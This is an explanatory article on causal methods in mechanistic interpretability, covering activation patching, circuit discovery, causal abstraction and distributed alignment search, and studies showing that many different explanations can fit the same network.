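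| The model does well after an intervention on the world | Its behaviour fits the effects of that intervention | It has not learned those effects, or can't use what it has learned |

The rows are not ranked, because the tests measure different things. A model could fail to learn a related task quickly and still respond correctly to edits, as the Othello results suggest. To use probes and edits, researchers must also already have a candidate for the true state, such as an Othello board. These methods can confirm that a network has learned a known structure, but they are less suited to finding one that nobody has thought of.

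Intervening on the world is the most direct way to test whether a model has learned the right causal direction, but one intervention may not be enough. Suppose lamp A controls lamp B, and the two match 80% of the time. If someone sets A by tossing a coin, a model that has learned only the correlation will still predict B from A correctly 80% of the time, because A is the cause. If someone sets B by tossing a coin instead, A no longer gives any information about B. A model that has learned the causal relation and is told about the intervention will then give each state of B 50% probability, while one that has learned only the correlation will still give a match 80% probability.

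## How can experiments recover the causal structure inside a neural network?

Experimenting on a neural network is much easier than experimenting on the world. The researchers who edited Othello-GPT's internal record of the board could read every internal value, change any of them, and rerun the same game with everything else the same. A doctor who treats a patient can't rerun the same illness without the treatment. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate the smallest parts of a network perfectly, which they can't do with the weather, a brain or an economy.

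A neural network's weights give its full causal graph, but that graph is too large for anyone to understand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of networks, therefore look for a much simpler causal model and test by experiment whether the network works that way.

### The network as a structural causal model

A trained network is an SCM whose variables are the inputs, the activity of each unit and the output. A typical unit multiplies the activities it receives by fixed weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. That calculation is the unit's equation, and the causal graph has an arrow from each unit to every unit that uses its activity.

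Geiger and colleagues leave out the noise terms because the calculation is deterministic. In the hospital example, even randomised trials could not settle what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment. For a network, a researcher can answer this kind of question by running the same input again with one value changed. (A language model may choose its words at random, but the input determines their probabilities.)

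Correlations inside a network can still mislead, as in the example of the language model that refuses harmful requests. Researchers therefore test for causal effects by overwriting the network's internal activity.

### Activation patching and mediation analysis

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity in one run with activity from another. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, use sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the network should complete with "Mary". The procedure is:

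1. Run the network on this sentence and record how strongly it prefers "Mary" to "John".
2. Run it on a sentence with the opposite answer, for example one in which Mary gives the apple, and store its internal activity.
3. Run the first sentence again, but overwrite one part of the network with that part's stored activity. The part might be an attention head, which moves information from one word's position to another's.
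4. Let the rest of the network compute as usual, and record the preference again.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of patching a part S on an input x as

effect = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S ← h))

where f is the network, M is a score such as the preference for "Mary", and h is the replacement activity. Some researchers set h to zero or to the part's average activity. Activity from another input has the advantage that the part really does take that value in normal use. The choice of the second sentence also affects what the experiment measures. If it contains a random name instead of "John", the test shows how the network prefers "Mary" to a random name, which may be an easier task.

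Activation patching is closely related to causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause has its effect. According to Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Vig and others used mediation analysis in 2020 to trace gender bias through the layers of a language model. To see what it estimates, take a network with one input x, one internal unit h and an output y:

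- h ← 2 × x
- y ← x + h + x × h

When x is 0, so are h and y. The table shows three ways of changing x to 1.

| Effect | Value of x used for y | Value of h | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total: change the input and let h respond | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Indirect: keep the input, but give h its new value | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Direct: change the input, but hold h at its old value | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Activation patching measures the indirect effect. The direct and indirect effects add up to 3, not the total effect of 5, because the term x × h contributes only if both x and h change. The effects of separate patches therefore need not sum to the total effect, unlike Shapley values.

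A part can also matter even if patching it on its own has no effect. Suppose two heads carry the name "Mary", and the output depends on whichever signal is stronger. Patching either head alone leaves the output unchanged, but patching both changes it. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways.

### From single effects to a circuit

A circuit is a part of a network's computation that researchers believe produces a given behaviour. To find one, they often patch the connections between components instead of whole components. A method called ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, removing each connection if patching it changes the score by less than a chosen threshold.

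ACDC needs a separate run for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effects of all the connections from two ordinary runs and one calculation of gradients. The gradients measure how sensitive the score is to small changes, so the estimates can be wrong if the score responds differently to a large change.

To test a circuit, researchers keep its activity and patch everything else. Mueller and colleagues measure the result as

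faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

where m is the preference for the right answer and "nothing" means that they patch the whole network. If the full network prefers "Mary" by 4 points, the fully patched one prefers "John" by 4, and the circuit prefers "Mary" by 2, the circuit's faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75.

One of the best-understood circuits continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, it predicts C. Barez and colleagues describe how it works in a small transformer with two layers:

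1. A head in the first layer copies information about each symbol to the next position, so the position of C now also contains information about B.
2. At the second B, a head in the next layer looks for a position that contains information about an earlier B. It finds C and predicts it.

These two heads are sufficient for the behaviour in the small model, but the mechanism is more complicated in larger ones. According to the survey, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it underlies.

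### Causal abstraction

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter, but someone still has to work out what they compute. Causal abstraction starts with a proposed answer in the form of a simple algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on it have the same effects as matching interventions on the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks that it uses this algorithm:

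- S ← a + b
- output ← S + c

She also needs an alignment map, which specifies which part of the network's activity stands for which variable of the algorithm. Suppose hers assigns S to a group of units, H. She can test the proposal with an interchange intervention, which swaps internal values between two runs:

1. Run the algorithm on a base input, (1, 2, 3). S is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6). S is 9 and the output is 15.
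3. Run it on the base input again, but set S to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite H with its activity from the source run.
5. The network passes if it also outputs 12.

The network would not give 12 for either input on its own. The output would stay at 6 if H were irrelevant and change to 15 if H contained the full sum.

This pair of inputs has a weakness, however. Each source number is 3 higher than the matching base number, so the result is 12 whichever two numbers the network adds first. A source of (10, 0, 0) distinguishes the possibilities:

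| What H contains | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (10, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 1 |
| a + c | 12 | 12 |
| The finished sum | 15 | 10 |
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

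IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[N(b; H ← H(s)) = A(b; S ← S(s))]

The sum runs over n pairs of a base b and a source s. N and A are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after the swap, and 1[…] is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. Mueller and colleagues warn that careless sampling of pairs can leave out crucial cases. What counts as a good score also depends on the task, since a network that can only answer "yes" or "no" will often match the algorithm by chance.

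An alignment map can assign several units to one variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example in which the algorithm first checks whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal. The network does this with two units:

- h₁ ← the larger of 0 and x₁ − x₂
- h₂ ← the larger of 0 and x₂ − x₁

The inputs are equal exactly when h₁ and h₂ are equal. Neither unit alone is enough to determine whether the inputs are equal. For example, h₁ is 0 both when the inputs match and when x₂ is larger. The network also contains units that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. An abstraction may ignore these units as long as it predicts the effects of the interventions correctly.

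### Variables spread across many units

The previous example needed only the right pair of units, but often no group of units stores one variable separately from the others. Suppose the network that adds three numbers mixes S and c in two units:

- h₁ ← 0.8 × S − 0.6 × c
- h₂ ← 0.6 × S + 0.8 × c
- output ← 0.2 × h₁ + 1.4 × h₂

The output is still S + c, and the algorithm still predicts 12 for the swap between (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). Swapping either unit alone gives a different answer.

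| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Source | 3.6 | 10.2 | 15 |
| Base with the source's h₁ | 3.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Base with the source's h₂ | 0.6 | 10.2 | 14.4 |
| Base with the source's S | 5.4 | 7.8 | 12 |

To swap S itself, we can treat h₁ and h₂ as coordinates on a plane and rotate the axes until one measures S and the other c. We then take the S coordinate from the source, keep the c coordinate from the base, and rotate back. This gives the values in the last row.

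Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that training adjusts only the alignment, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. DAS starts with a random rotation, swaps the values along the chosen directions between two runs, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the output closer to the prediction, and repeats this for many pairs of runs.

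Because DAS searches for a rotation that makes the network agree with the causal model, a high score on its training pairs is weak evidence that the network implements that model. Researchers need to test the rotation on new inputs and check whether the search can get similar scores from a network that hasn't learned the task.

### How Alpaca checks a price

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied this approach to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

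The researchers proposed four algorithms that compute different intermediate values but all answer every question correctly, so correct answers alone can't distinguish them. They used a version of DAS that also learns how many directions each variable needs.

| Algorithm | Internal variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
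| Both boundaries | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The point halfway between the limits | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Bracket | Both limits together, as one variable | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

For example, suppose the base question has limits of $2 and $6 and a price of $1, so the answer is no. In the source question, the limits are $3 and $7 and the price is $5, which is above the lower limit. If we copy only that fact into the base run, the left-boundary algorithm changes its answer to yes, because $1 is below the base question's upper limit of $6. For this swap to count towards the IIA, Alpaca must change its answer too.

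Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca compares the price with each boundary. The left-boundary result is consistent with this, because the left-boundary algorithm is a less detailed version of the one with both boundaries.

The scores in the table are the best across many layers and word positions, which tends to inflate them. The additional tests are more convincing. An alignment learned with one pair of price limits reached an IIA of 0.95 with another pair. IIA was 0.83 when the researchers added irrelevant text before the question, and also when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". In a network with random weights, the search found alignments with an IIA of up to 0.69, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.66. The IIA of these alignments fell to 0 in all the additional tests.

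The evidence against the other two algorithms is weaker. Their scores were somewhat higher than those from a random rotation, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a variable doesn't prove it is absent. They also say that even an abstraction with perfect IIA might not be the only correct one.

### Results on newer models

Mueller and colleagues tested DAS on newer language models, although the largest, Llama-3.1, has only 8 billion parameters. The results varied greatly across tasks.

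In one task, the model reads that a box is brown and then chooses the box's colour from four lettered options. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then retrieves its letter. In each model's best layer, the IIA for the position was 91% for Llama-3.1, 93% for Gemma-2 and 100% for Qwen-2.5. This is strong evidence that these models work out the position before the letter.

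The proposed algorithm for two-digit addition carries a one, as children learn to do at school. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carried one with the source's zero should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best IIA was 65% for Llama-3.1 and 35% for Gemma-2, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance. Llama-3.1 answered 96% of the addition questions correctly, so a model can be very good at addition even when DAS can't clearly detect the school method. Either the model adds in some other way, or it stores the carried one in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

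*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on the same benchmark. One team entered two extensions of DAS that allow curved as well as straight-line relationships. The table shows the best IIA in any layer of Llama-3.1. The questions about cities test whether a swap can change, for example, the country without changing the continent or the language.

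| Variable | DAS | Better of the two new methods |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option | 91% | 94% |
| Continent of a city | 83% | 89% |
| Language of a city | 70% | 79% |
| Country of a city | 64% | 79% |
| Carried one | 65% | 65% |

It is hard to tell how much of this is progress. Arad and colleagues warn that a very flexible alignment can itself learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the network. They call for further checks that the features these methods find exist in the model.

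Unlike DAS, sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to propose an algorithm first. They learn to describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and researchers interpret the features afterwards. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, these features were no better than individual units at isolating the proposed variables. They may still be useful for exploration, but a feature with a plausible label may not be the variable that the network uses.

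### Starting with a circuit or with an algorithm

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of looking for a mechanism. In "where-then-what" research, researchers find a circuit that reproduces a behaviour and then interpret it, as with the circuit for repeated sequences. In "what-then-where" research, they propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, as Wu and colleagues did with Alpaca.

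A circuit search can lead to a mechanism that nobody had thought of. Researchers usually test the circuit by measuring the circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different outputs. But a low error doesn't show what the circuit computes. To interpret the circuit's parts, researchers often look at which inputs activate each part most strongly, but this is only evidence of an association until they intervene.

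An algorithm makes more specific predictions, so an experiment can show that it is wrong. However, Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) adds that researchers usually have to specify the whole algorithm before they can begin. The obvious choice may be wrong. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as months. A researcher who expected arithmetic that starts again after 12 might have tested nothing else.

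The two approaches can give very different results, as they do for addition in Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues also scored circuits by how far their faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes. For arithmetic, the best methods had an average gap of 0.00 after rounding, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Researchers can therefore find connections that reproduce Llama's arithmetic almost perfectly and still not know whether it carries a one. The average is not very informative about very small circuits, though, because larger ones get most of the weight.

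Researchers can test circuit search more strictly by checking whether it finds a circuit they already know is there. Mueller and colleagues trained a network to contain one. The best method had a 0.81 chance of ranking a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it. Patching each connection separately, which measures its effect exactly, scored only 0.28. The score may be low because patching was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, or because the effects of removing connections one at a time don't predict the effect of removing many together.

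Newer tools are meant to produce circuits that are easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe Circuit Tracer, which replaces some of a language model's components with an approximation made of simpler features and graphs how those features influence one another for a single prompt. Because the graph describes the approximation, it may capture only part of the original model's mechanism. Researchers therefore still need to confirm the graph's main arrows by intervening on the original model.

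Combining the two approaches seems sensible, because a circuit narrows down where to look for an algorithm's variables. Mueller and colleagues did this for the sentences about Mary and John. They started with four attention heads that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 and searched within them for two variables, one for the name of the person giving the apple and one for that name's position in the sentence. They found evidence that the network represents the name and its position separately.

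### A correct account of the model can be wrong about the world

If researchers could test every swap and found an IIA of 1, they would have a correct simplified account of how the network produces its output, but the network might not match the causal relationships in the world. For example, a network that predicts whether patients will die in the hospital, using only whether they were treated, might add 15 percentage points to the predicted risk for treated patients. An algorithm that does the same would correctly predict the result of every swap, even if the treatment saves lives.

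Researchers can compare a network with the world by using a causal model of the world as the proposed algorithm. For the transformer that predicts planetary orbits, they could propose an algorithm that calculates the force of gravity as an intermediate step. A high IIA would be evidence that the network uses Newton's law, but researchers would need to know the law before they could run the test. If two SCMs fit the same observations, a high IIA for one would show that the network works like that SCM, without showing that the world does.

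## Is the structure found inside a network the only one that fits?

Even if an algorithm correctly predicts the result of every swap of a network's internal values, the network may not use that algorithm, because another may predict the same results. Observational data often fit several causal graphs, and networks present a similar problem even though researchers can run any experiment they like on them. In very small networks, where researchers can check nearly every possible explanation, thousands often fit.

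### One network with 45,000 explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

The first search tested every possible part of the network on its own and kept the 85 parts, or circuits, that computed XOR without error. It then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. It found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

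The second search started with two formulas for XOR and looked for groups of units that could stand for each formula's intermediate steps. A match counted only if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 1, meaning that the network gave the predicted output after every swap. The search found 159 separate matches, including some for each formula.

An invented network shows how the same units can have two interpretations:

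- h₁ ← A + B
- h₂ ← the larger of 0 and A + B − 0.5
- output ← 3 × h₁ − 4 × h₂

| Inputs that are 1 | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

If we count h₁ as true above 0.5 and h₂ as true above 1, then h₁ is "A or B" and h₂ is "A and B". If we instead count h₁ as true above 1.5 and h₂ as true above 0.25, then h₁ is "A and B" and h₂ is "A or B". Either way, the output is 1 exactly when "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false, so both interpretations fit the whole table.

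A swap can show whether h₁ is "A or B" or "A and B". If we take h₁ from a run in which neither input is 1 and put it into a run in which only one input is 1, the output falls from 1 to −2, which we can read as 0. This should happen if h₁ is "A or B". If h₁ were "A and B", it would be false in both runs, so the swap should change nothing. The search for interpretations used the units' activity on ordinary inputs rather than swaps, which probably explains part of the gap between 45,500 and 159.

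Some of the explanations also differ very little. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network, and these use only six sets of cut-offs between true and false. The four interpretations that share a set of cut-offs give every unit the same value for every input, and differ only in what a gate would output for a combination of values that no input produces. Four of 56 XOR formulas matched that network perfectly, but all four amount to "at least one, but not both", and some differ only in which of a unit's values counts as true.

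But some of the ambiguity is substantive. One unit in the same circuit stands for "not both" in half of the 24 interpretations and for "neither" in the other half. In the formula "at least one, but not both", either of two units could stand for "at least one".

### Larger networks and several tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches with an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match.

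The number fell as networks had to compute more logic gates at once, up to four gates, after which there was no significant change. This is some reason to think the problem might be less severe in language models, which have to do many things with the same units. But language models are also vastly larger, and the number rose with network size.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't check all of it, so they examined its last few layers, which had only three units each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. The whole network has at least that many, unless the earlier layers contain no valid circuit, in which case it has none. So the ambiguity persists with a larger network and real images, though the part they searched was still tiny.

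They acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should demonstrate it. That seems fair, although their experiments don't show that the problem persists in language models either.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Researchers can find even more matches if they allow more complicated alignment maps between a network's activity and an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five conditions, every network perfectly matches every algorithm for its task if the map can be any reversible function.

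Suppose one layer of a network only holds copies of two inputs, A and B, and the later layers output 1 if the copies differ by more than 0.5. A researcher proposes that this layer already computes P, whether at least one input is 1, and Q, whether both are. It doesn't, but an unrestricted map can compute P and Q itself from the copies of A and B.

The researcher copies P from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (0, 0). The algorithm predicts an output of 1, so the map has to put the layer into a state that leads to 1. It can use (0, 3), which no input produces but which the later layers will treat as a difference. The map can also produce a suitable state for every other swap. The IIA is then 1, although the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

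Each of the five conditions has a role in the proof:

| Condition | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts and digital images do | The map can treat each input separately |
| No layer loses any information about the input | The map can work out the input from any layer |
| Every output remains reachable from every layer | The map can always find a state that leads to the predicted output |
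| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare unit in every layer | The spare units can carry the rest of the information forward |
| The network solves the task | The network and the algorithm agree when nobody intervenes |

Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights almost surely meet the second condition if rounding is ignored. The third condition can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.

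The theorem does not cover networks that fail at the task, but experiments gave a similar result for those. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one in which John gives Mary an apple. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order in which the names reappear. With non-linear maps, IIA reached 100% in randomly weighted models of every size, even though these models cannot do the task.

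Non-linear maps also removed evidence about where a network stores a variable. In another task, a three-layer network had to decide whether two pairs of objects either both matched or both didn't. With linear maps, the IIA for "the first pair matches" was much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the third layer no longer kept the variable separate. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers.

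The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. For one algorithm, which copies the first object and makes all its comparisons at the end, the IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm.

### Allowing only linear maps

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations that distributed alignment search (DAS) uses. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and was close to perfect only once training was complete. This fits the Alpaca study, in which a linear search on a network with random weights did barely better than always giving the most common answer. Results from linear maps therefore seem to depend more on what the network has learned. However, Sutter and colleagues note that the IIA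 of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even these maps may learn part of the task.

The restriction also depends on the assumption that networks store variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, point to small networks that store symbols in a clearly non-linear way after being trained to repeat sequences. But they know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. The lack of known cases is only modest evidence for the assumption, because most of the searches they describe were only for linear variables.

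Allowing only linear maps doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. The 159 matches in the XOR network assigned each variable to particular units, a stricter limit on location than allowing any rotation.

### Swaps that act through silent units

A linear map can also find a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and others showed that a swap along such a direction can change the output by activating a dormant pathway, an effect they called an interpretability illusion. Here is an invented network in which F is either −1 or 1:

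- h₁ ← F (later layers ignore this unit)
- h₂ ← 0, whatever the input
- h₃ ← F
- output ← h₃ + 2 × h₂

In normal use, only h₃ affects the output. Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone between two runs doesn't change it. But a search over rotations can combine h₁ and h₂ into one direction and swap h₁ + h₂ while keeping h₁ − h₂ fixed.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
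| F = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F = −1, with h₁ + h₂ from the other run | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The output changes from −1 to 1, as it would if the researcher had swapped h₃. The opposite swap also works, so the combined direction has a perfect IIA. The swaps work because h₁ contains the value of F and h₂ can affect the output, although neither unit does both.

In a published reply, according to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and others argued that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a method, and that whether something is an illusion depends on the definition of causality. They also pointed out, as Méloux and colleagues report, that an explanation found by DAS still lets people control the network and predict what it will do after an intervention.

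This is true of the combined direction, and it is enough for someone who only wants to change the output. But it would mislead anyone who wants to know how the network reached its original answer, because h₂ was 0 throughout. An additional experiment reveals the mistake, because setting both h₁ and h₂ to 0 leaves every normal output unchanged, while setting h₃ to 0 does not.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations, as long as each one is useful for prediction or control. They compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms. The comparison works if two explanations predict the same result for every experiment. An explanation based on h₁ and h₂ and one based on h₃ predict different results when someone sets h₃ to 0, so there is no need to accept both as accounts of how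 the network normally works.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations that no experiment separates. In their networks, choosing the simplest did not leave a single explanation, and it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more unit.

### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem, but they don't think it makes causal abstraction uninformative when the map is unrestricted. A researcher can still use an unrestricted map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. In their view, this means the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, though not every implementation makes a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do with untested inputs or after more training, and a good explanation should help them predict this.

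They give the example of a child who can tell whether two pairs of objects are alike, when one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces. She may do this by judging each pair separately and then comparing the judgements. If so, and if she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed with a pair of arrows. If she fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad.

A different method would solve the original task equally well by checking whether the first pair matches and then computing the final answer directly from all four objects. This method never checks the second pair separately. But the two values it computes determine whether the second pair matches, so a sufficiently flexible map can treat that result as one of the method's variables. Geiger and colleagues count this as an implementation in their minimal sense, but agree that it may be a poor explanation of how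 the child thinks.

Sutter and colleagues' own results show the value of testing predictions. When they trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the IIA was low, so the high scores on familiar names had not revealed a general way of handling names. Geiger and colleagues, however, cite work by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as one with a price in a different currency.

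This seems the most useful reply to the theorem because it gives researchers a test that an explanation can fail. However, the result depends on which new cases they choose. The maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so a routine test on unseen data would have missed the problem. Two explanations can also make the same predictions for every new case researchers think to try.

### Different circuits that do the same job

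Many of the competing explanations might be versions of a single mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as A B C D … A B C. The researchers varied only how common the symbols were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran the circuit-finding method ACDC three times for each model and condition, producing 75 circuits.

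The circuits for different bands had different connections, and the circuits for rare symbols were larger. These differences don't show that the models copy rare and common symbols in different ways, because the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits also helped with symbols from other bands. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between bands also gave no sign of different mechanisms. Repeated searches within a single band found different circuits that did the same job.

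A finding of no difference is convincing only if the tests could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue, and to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, direct experiments showed that copying and recall relied on different components, and the researchers' tests detected the difference.

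They also found that a common way of testing circuits is too lenient. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each component in a circuit, including those the search rejected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid that different circuits were interchangeable.

This is the best evidence so far that multiple circuits exist in real language models, and that the differences between these circuits can be harmless. However, the study used only one main task, with a smaller replication on matching verbs to their subjects, and the models are small by 2026 standards. The transfer test could miss accuracy differences smaller than about one to three percentage points. The study compared connections between whole components, so it could not detect different mechanisms inside a component.

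Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a general rule for when two explanations count as the same. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they use an approximation to compare two networks:

1. Change parts of the first network that lie outside its circuit. This gives a variant that should work in the same way.
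2. Check whether the first network's internal activity is more similar to that of its variant or to that of the second network.
3. Do the same starting from the second network.
4. Repeat many times. The score is near 1 if the networks are no more similar to their own variants than to each other, and 0 if they are always more similar to their own variants.

They tested this on transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six methods sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

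Researchers can use the method without knowing what either network computes, but they need a circuit to show which parts are safe to change. A mistake in the circuit could make the two networks look more or less alike than they are.

Sun and Toneva's rule would merge XOR formulas that differ only in which value of a unit is labeled true. It would keep "at least one, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" separate, because a network could implement one and not the other. If a network matched both of these formulas perfectly, the rule would not show which one to prefer.

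A set of interchangeable circuits resembles a Markov equivalence class of causal graphs. However, graphs in the same class can imply different results for an intervention, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues treat circuits as interchangeable partly because interventions gave similar results. Being unable to single out one circuit is therefore a smaller problem than being unable to single out one graph, provided that the interventions covered the cases that matter.

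### Features that depend on the size of the autoencoder

Researchers sometimes treat the features that sparse autoencoders find as the basic units of a network's computation. If that were right, autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same network should find largely the same features.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Leask and others tested whether the structure found inside a network is the only one that fits. They inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and found that the smaller one lacked about a third of the larger one's features.

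The missing third is not very damaging by itself, since a larger autoencoder may capture details that a smaller one has no room for. More seriously, Leask and others also found that features from the larger autoencoder break down into combinations of features from the smaller one. A researcher's claim that a certain feature caused an output may therefore depend on the size of autoencoder she chose.

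### Stating what a causal claim assumes

Lin and Liu argue that researchers should have stated such assumptions before others discovered that they could fail. A patching experiment shows that swapping a part of the network changed the output. To conclude that that part is the mechanism, a researcher must also assume, for example, that the swap did not activate a dormant pathway.

In a review of 10 papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and related methods, none had a section on the assumptions needed to identify a cause, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed. Only two clearly separated the score from those assumptions, and both were mainly about how such methods fail.

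Two people then coded a set of 30 papers and recorded no such section in any of them. This adds little, because they worked only from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year and venue, so they couldn't have seen a section in the main text. They also agreed in only 57% of cases on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions. The result for the 10 papers is more informative because it drew on the main text, but one person did all the coding. Lin and Liu also chose those papers by hand, so they don't claim to have measured how common the problem is.

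Their proposal does not depend on those numbers. They borrow it from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect usually explain what would have to be true for their data to identify it. They want papers on the internals of networks to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy for identifying the cause.
3. List the assumptions it needs.
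4. Test at least one of them.
5. Explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

Stating an assumption shows other researchers what to test, though it doesn't make the assumption true. The Alpaca study, one of the 10 papers, reported several useful checks and acknowledged that other algorithms might fit. Under this proposal, it might also have stated its assumptions that Alpaca stores the result of each price comparison linearly and that the swaps don't work through a dormant pathway. If the second assumption were false, the study would still show that people can control Alpaca's answers as if it compared the price with each limit, but not that Alpaca normally makes those comparisons.

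## What would a complete causal explanation of an AI system require?

Lin and Liu want researchers to state the assumptions behind each causal claim about a network. In March 2026, Karimi argued that a complete explanation of an AI system requires the true structural causal model (SCM). He also argues that explainable AI is causal inference, and that researchers can't agree on methods because they have mostly not looked for the causal model that would show which explanations are correct.

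### Six questions and two theorems

Karimi reduces what people ask of explainable AI to six questions, two for each level of Pearl's ladder.

| Subject | Questions | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The data | What explains their distribution? What underlying factors generate them? | Association |
| The model | How does it turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? | Intervention |
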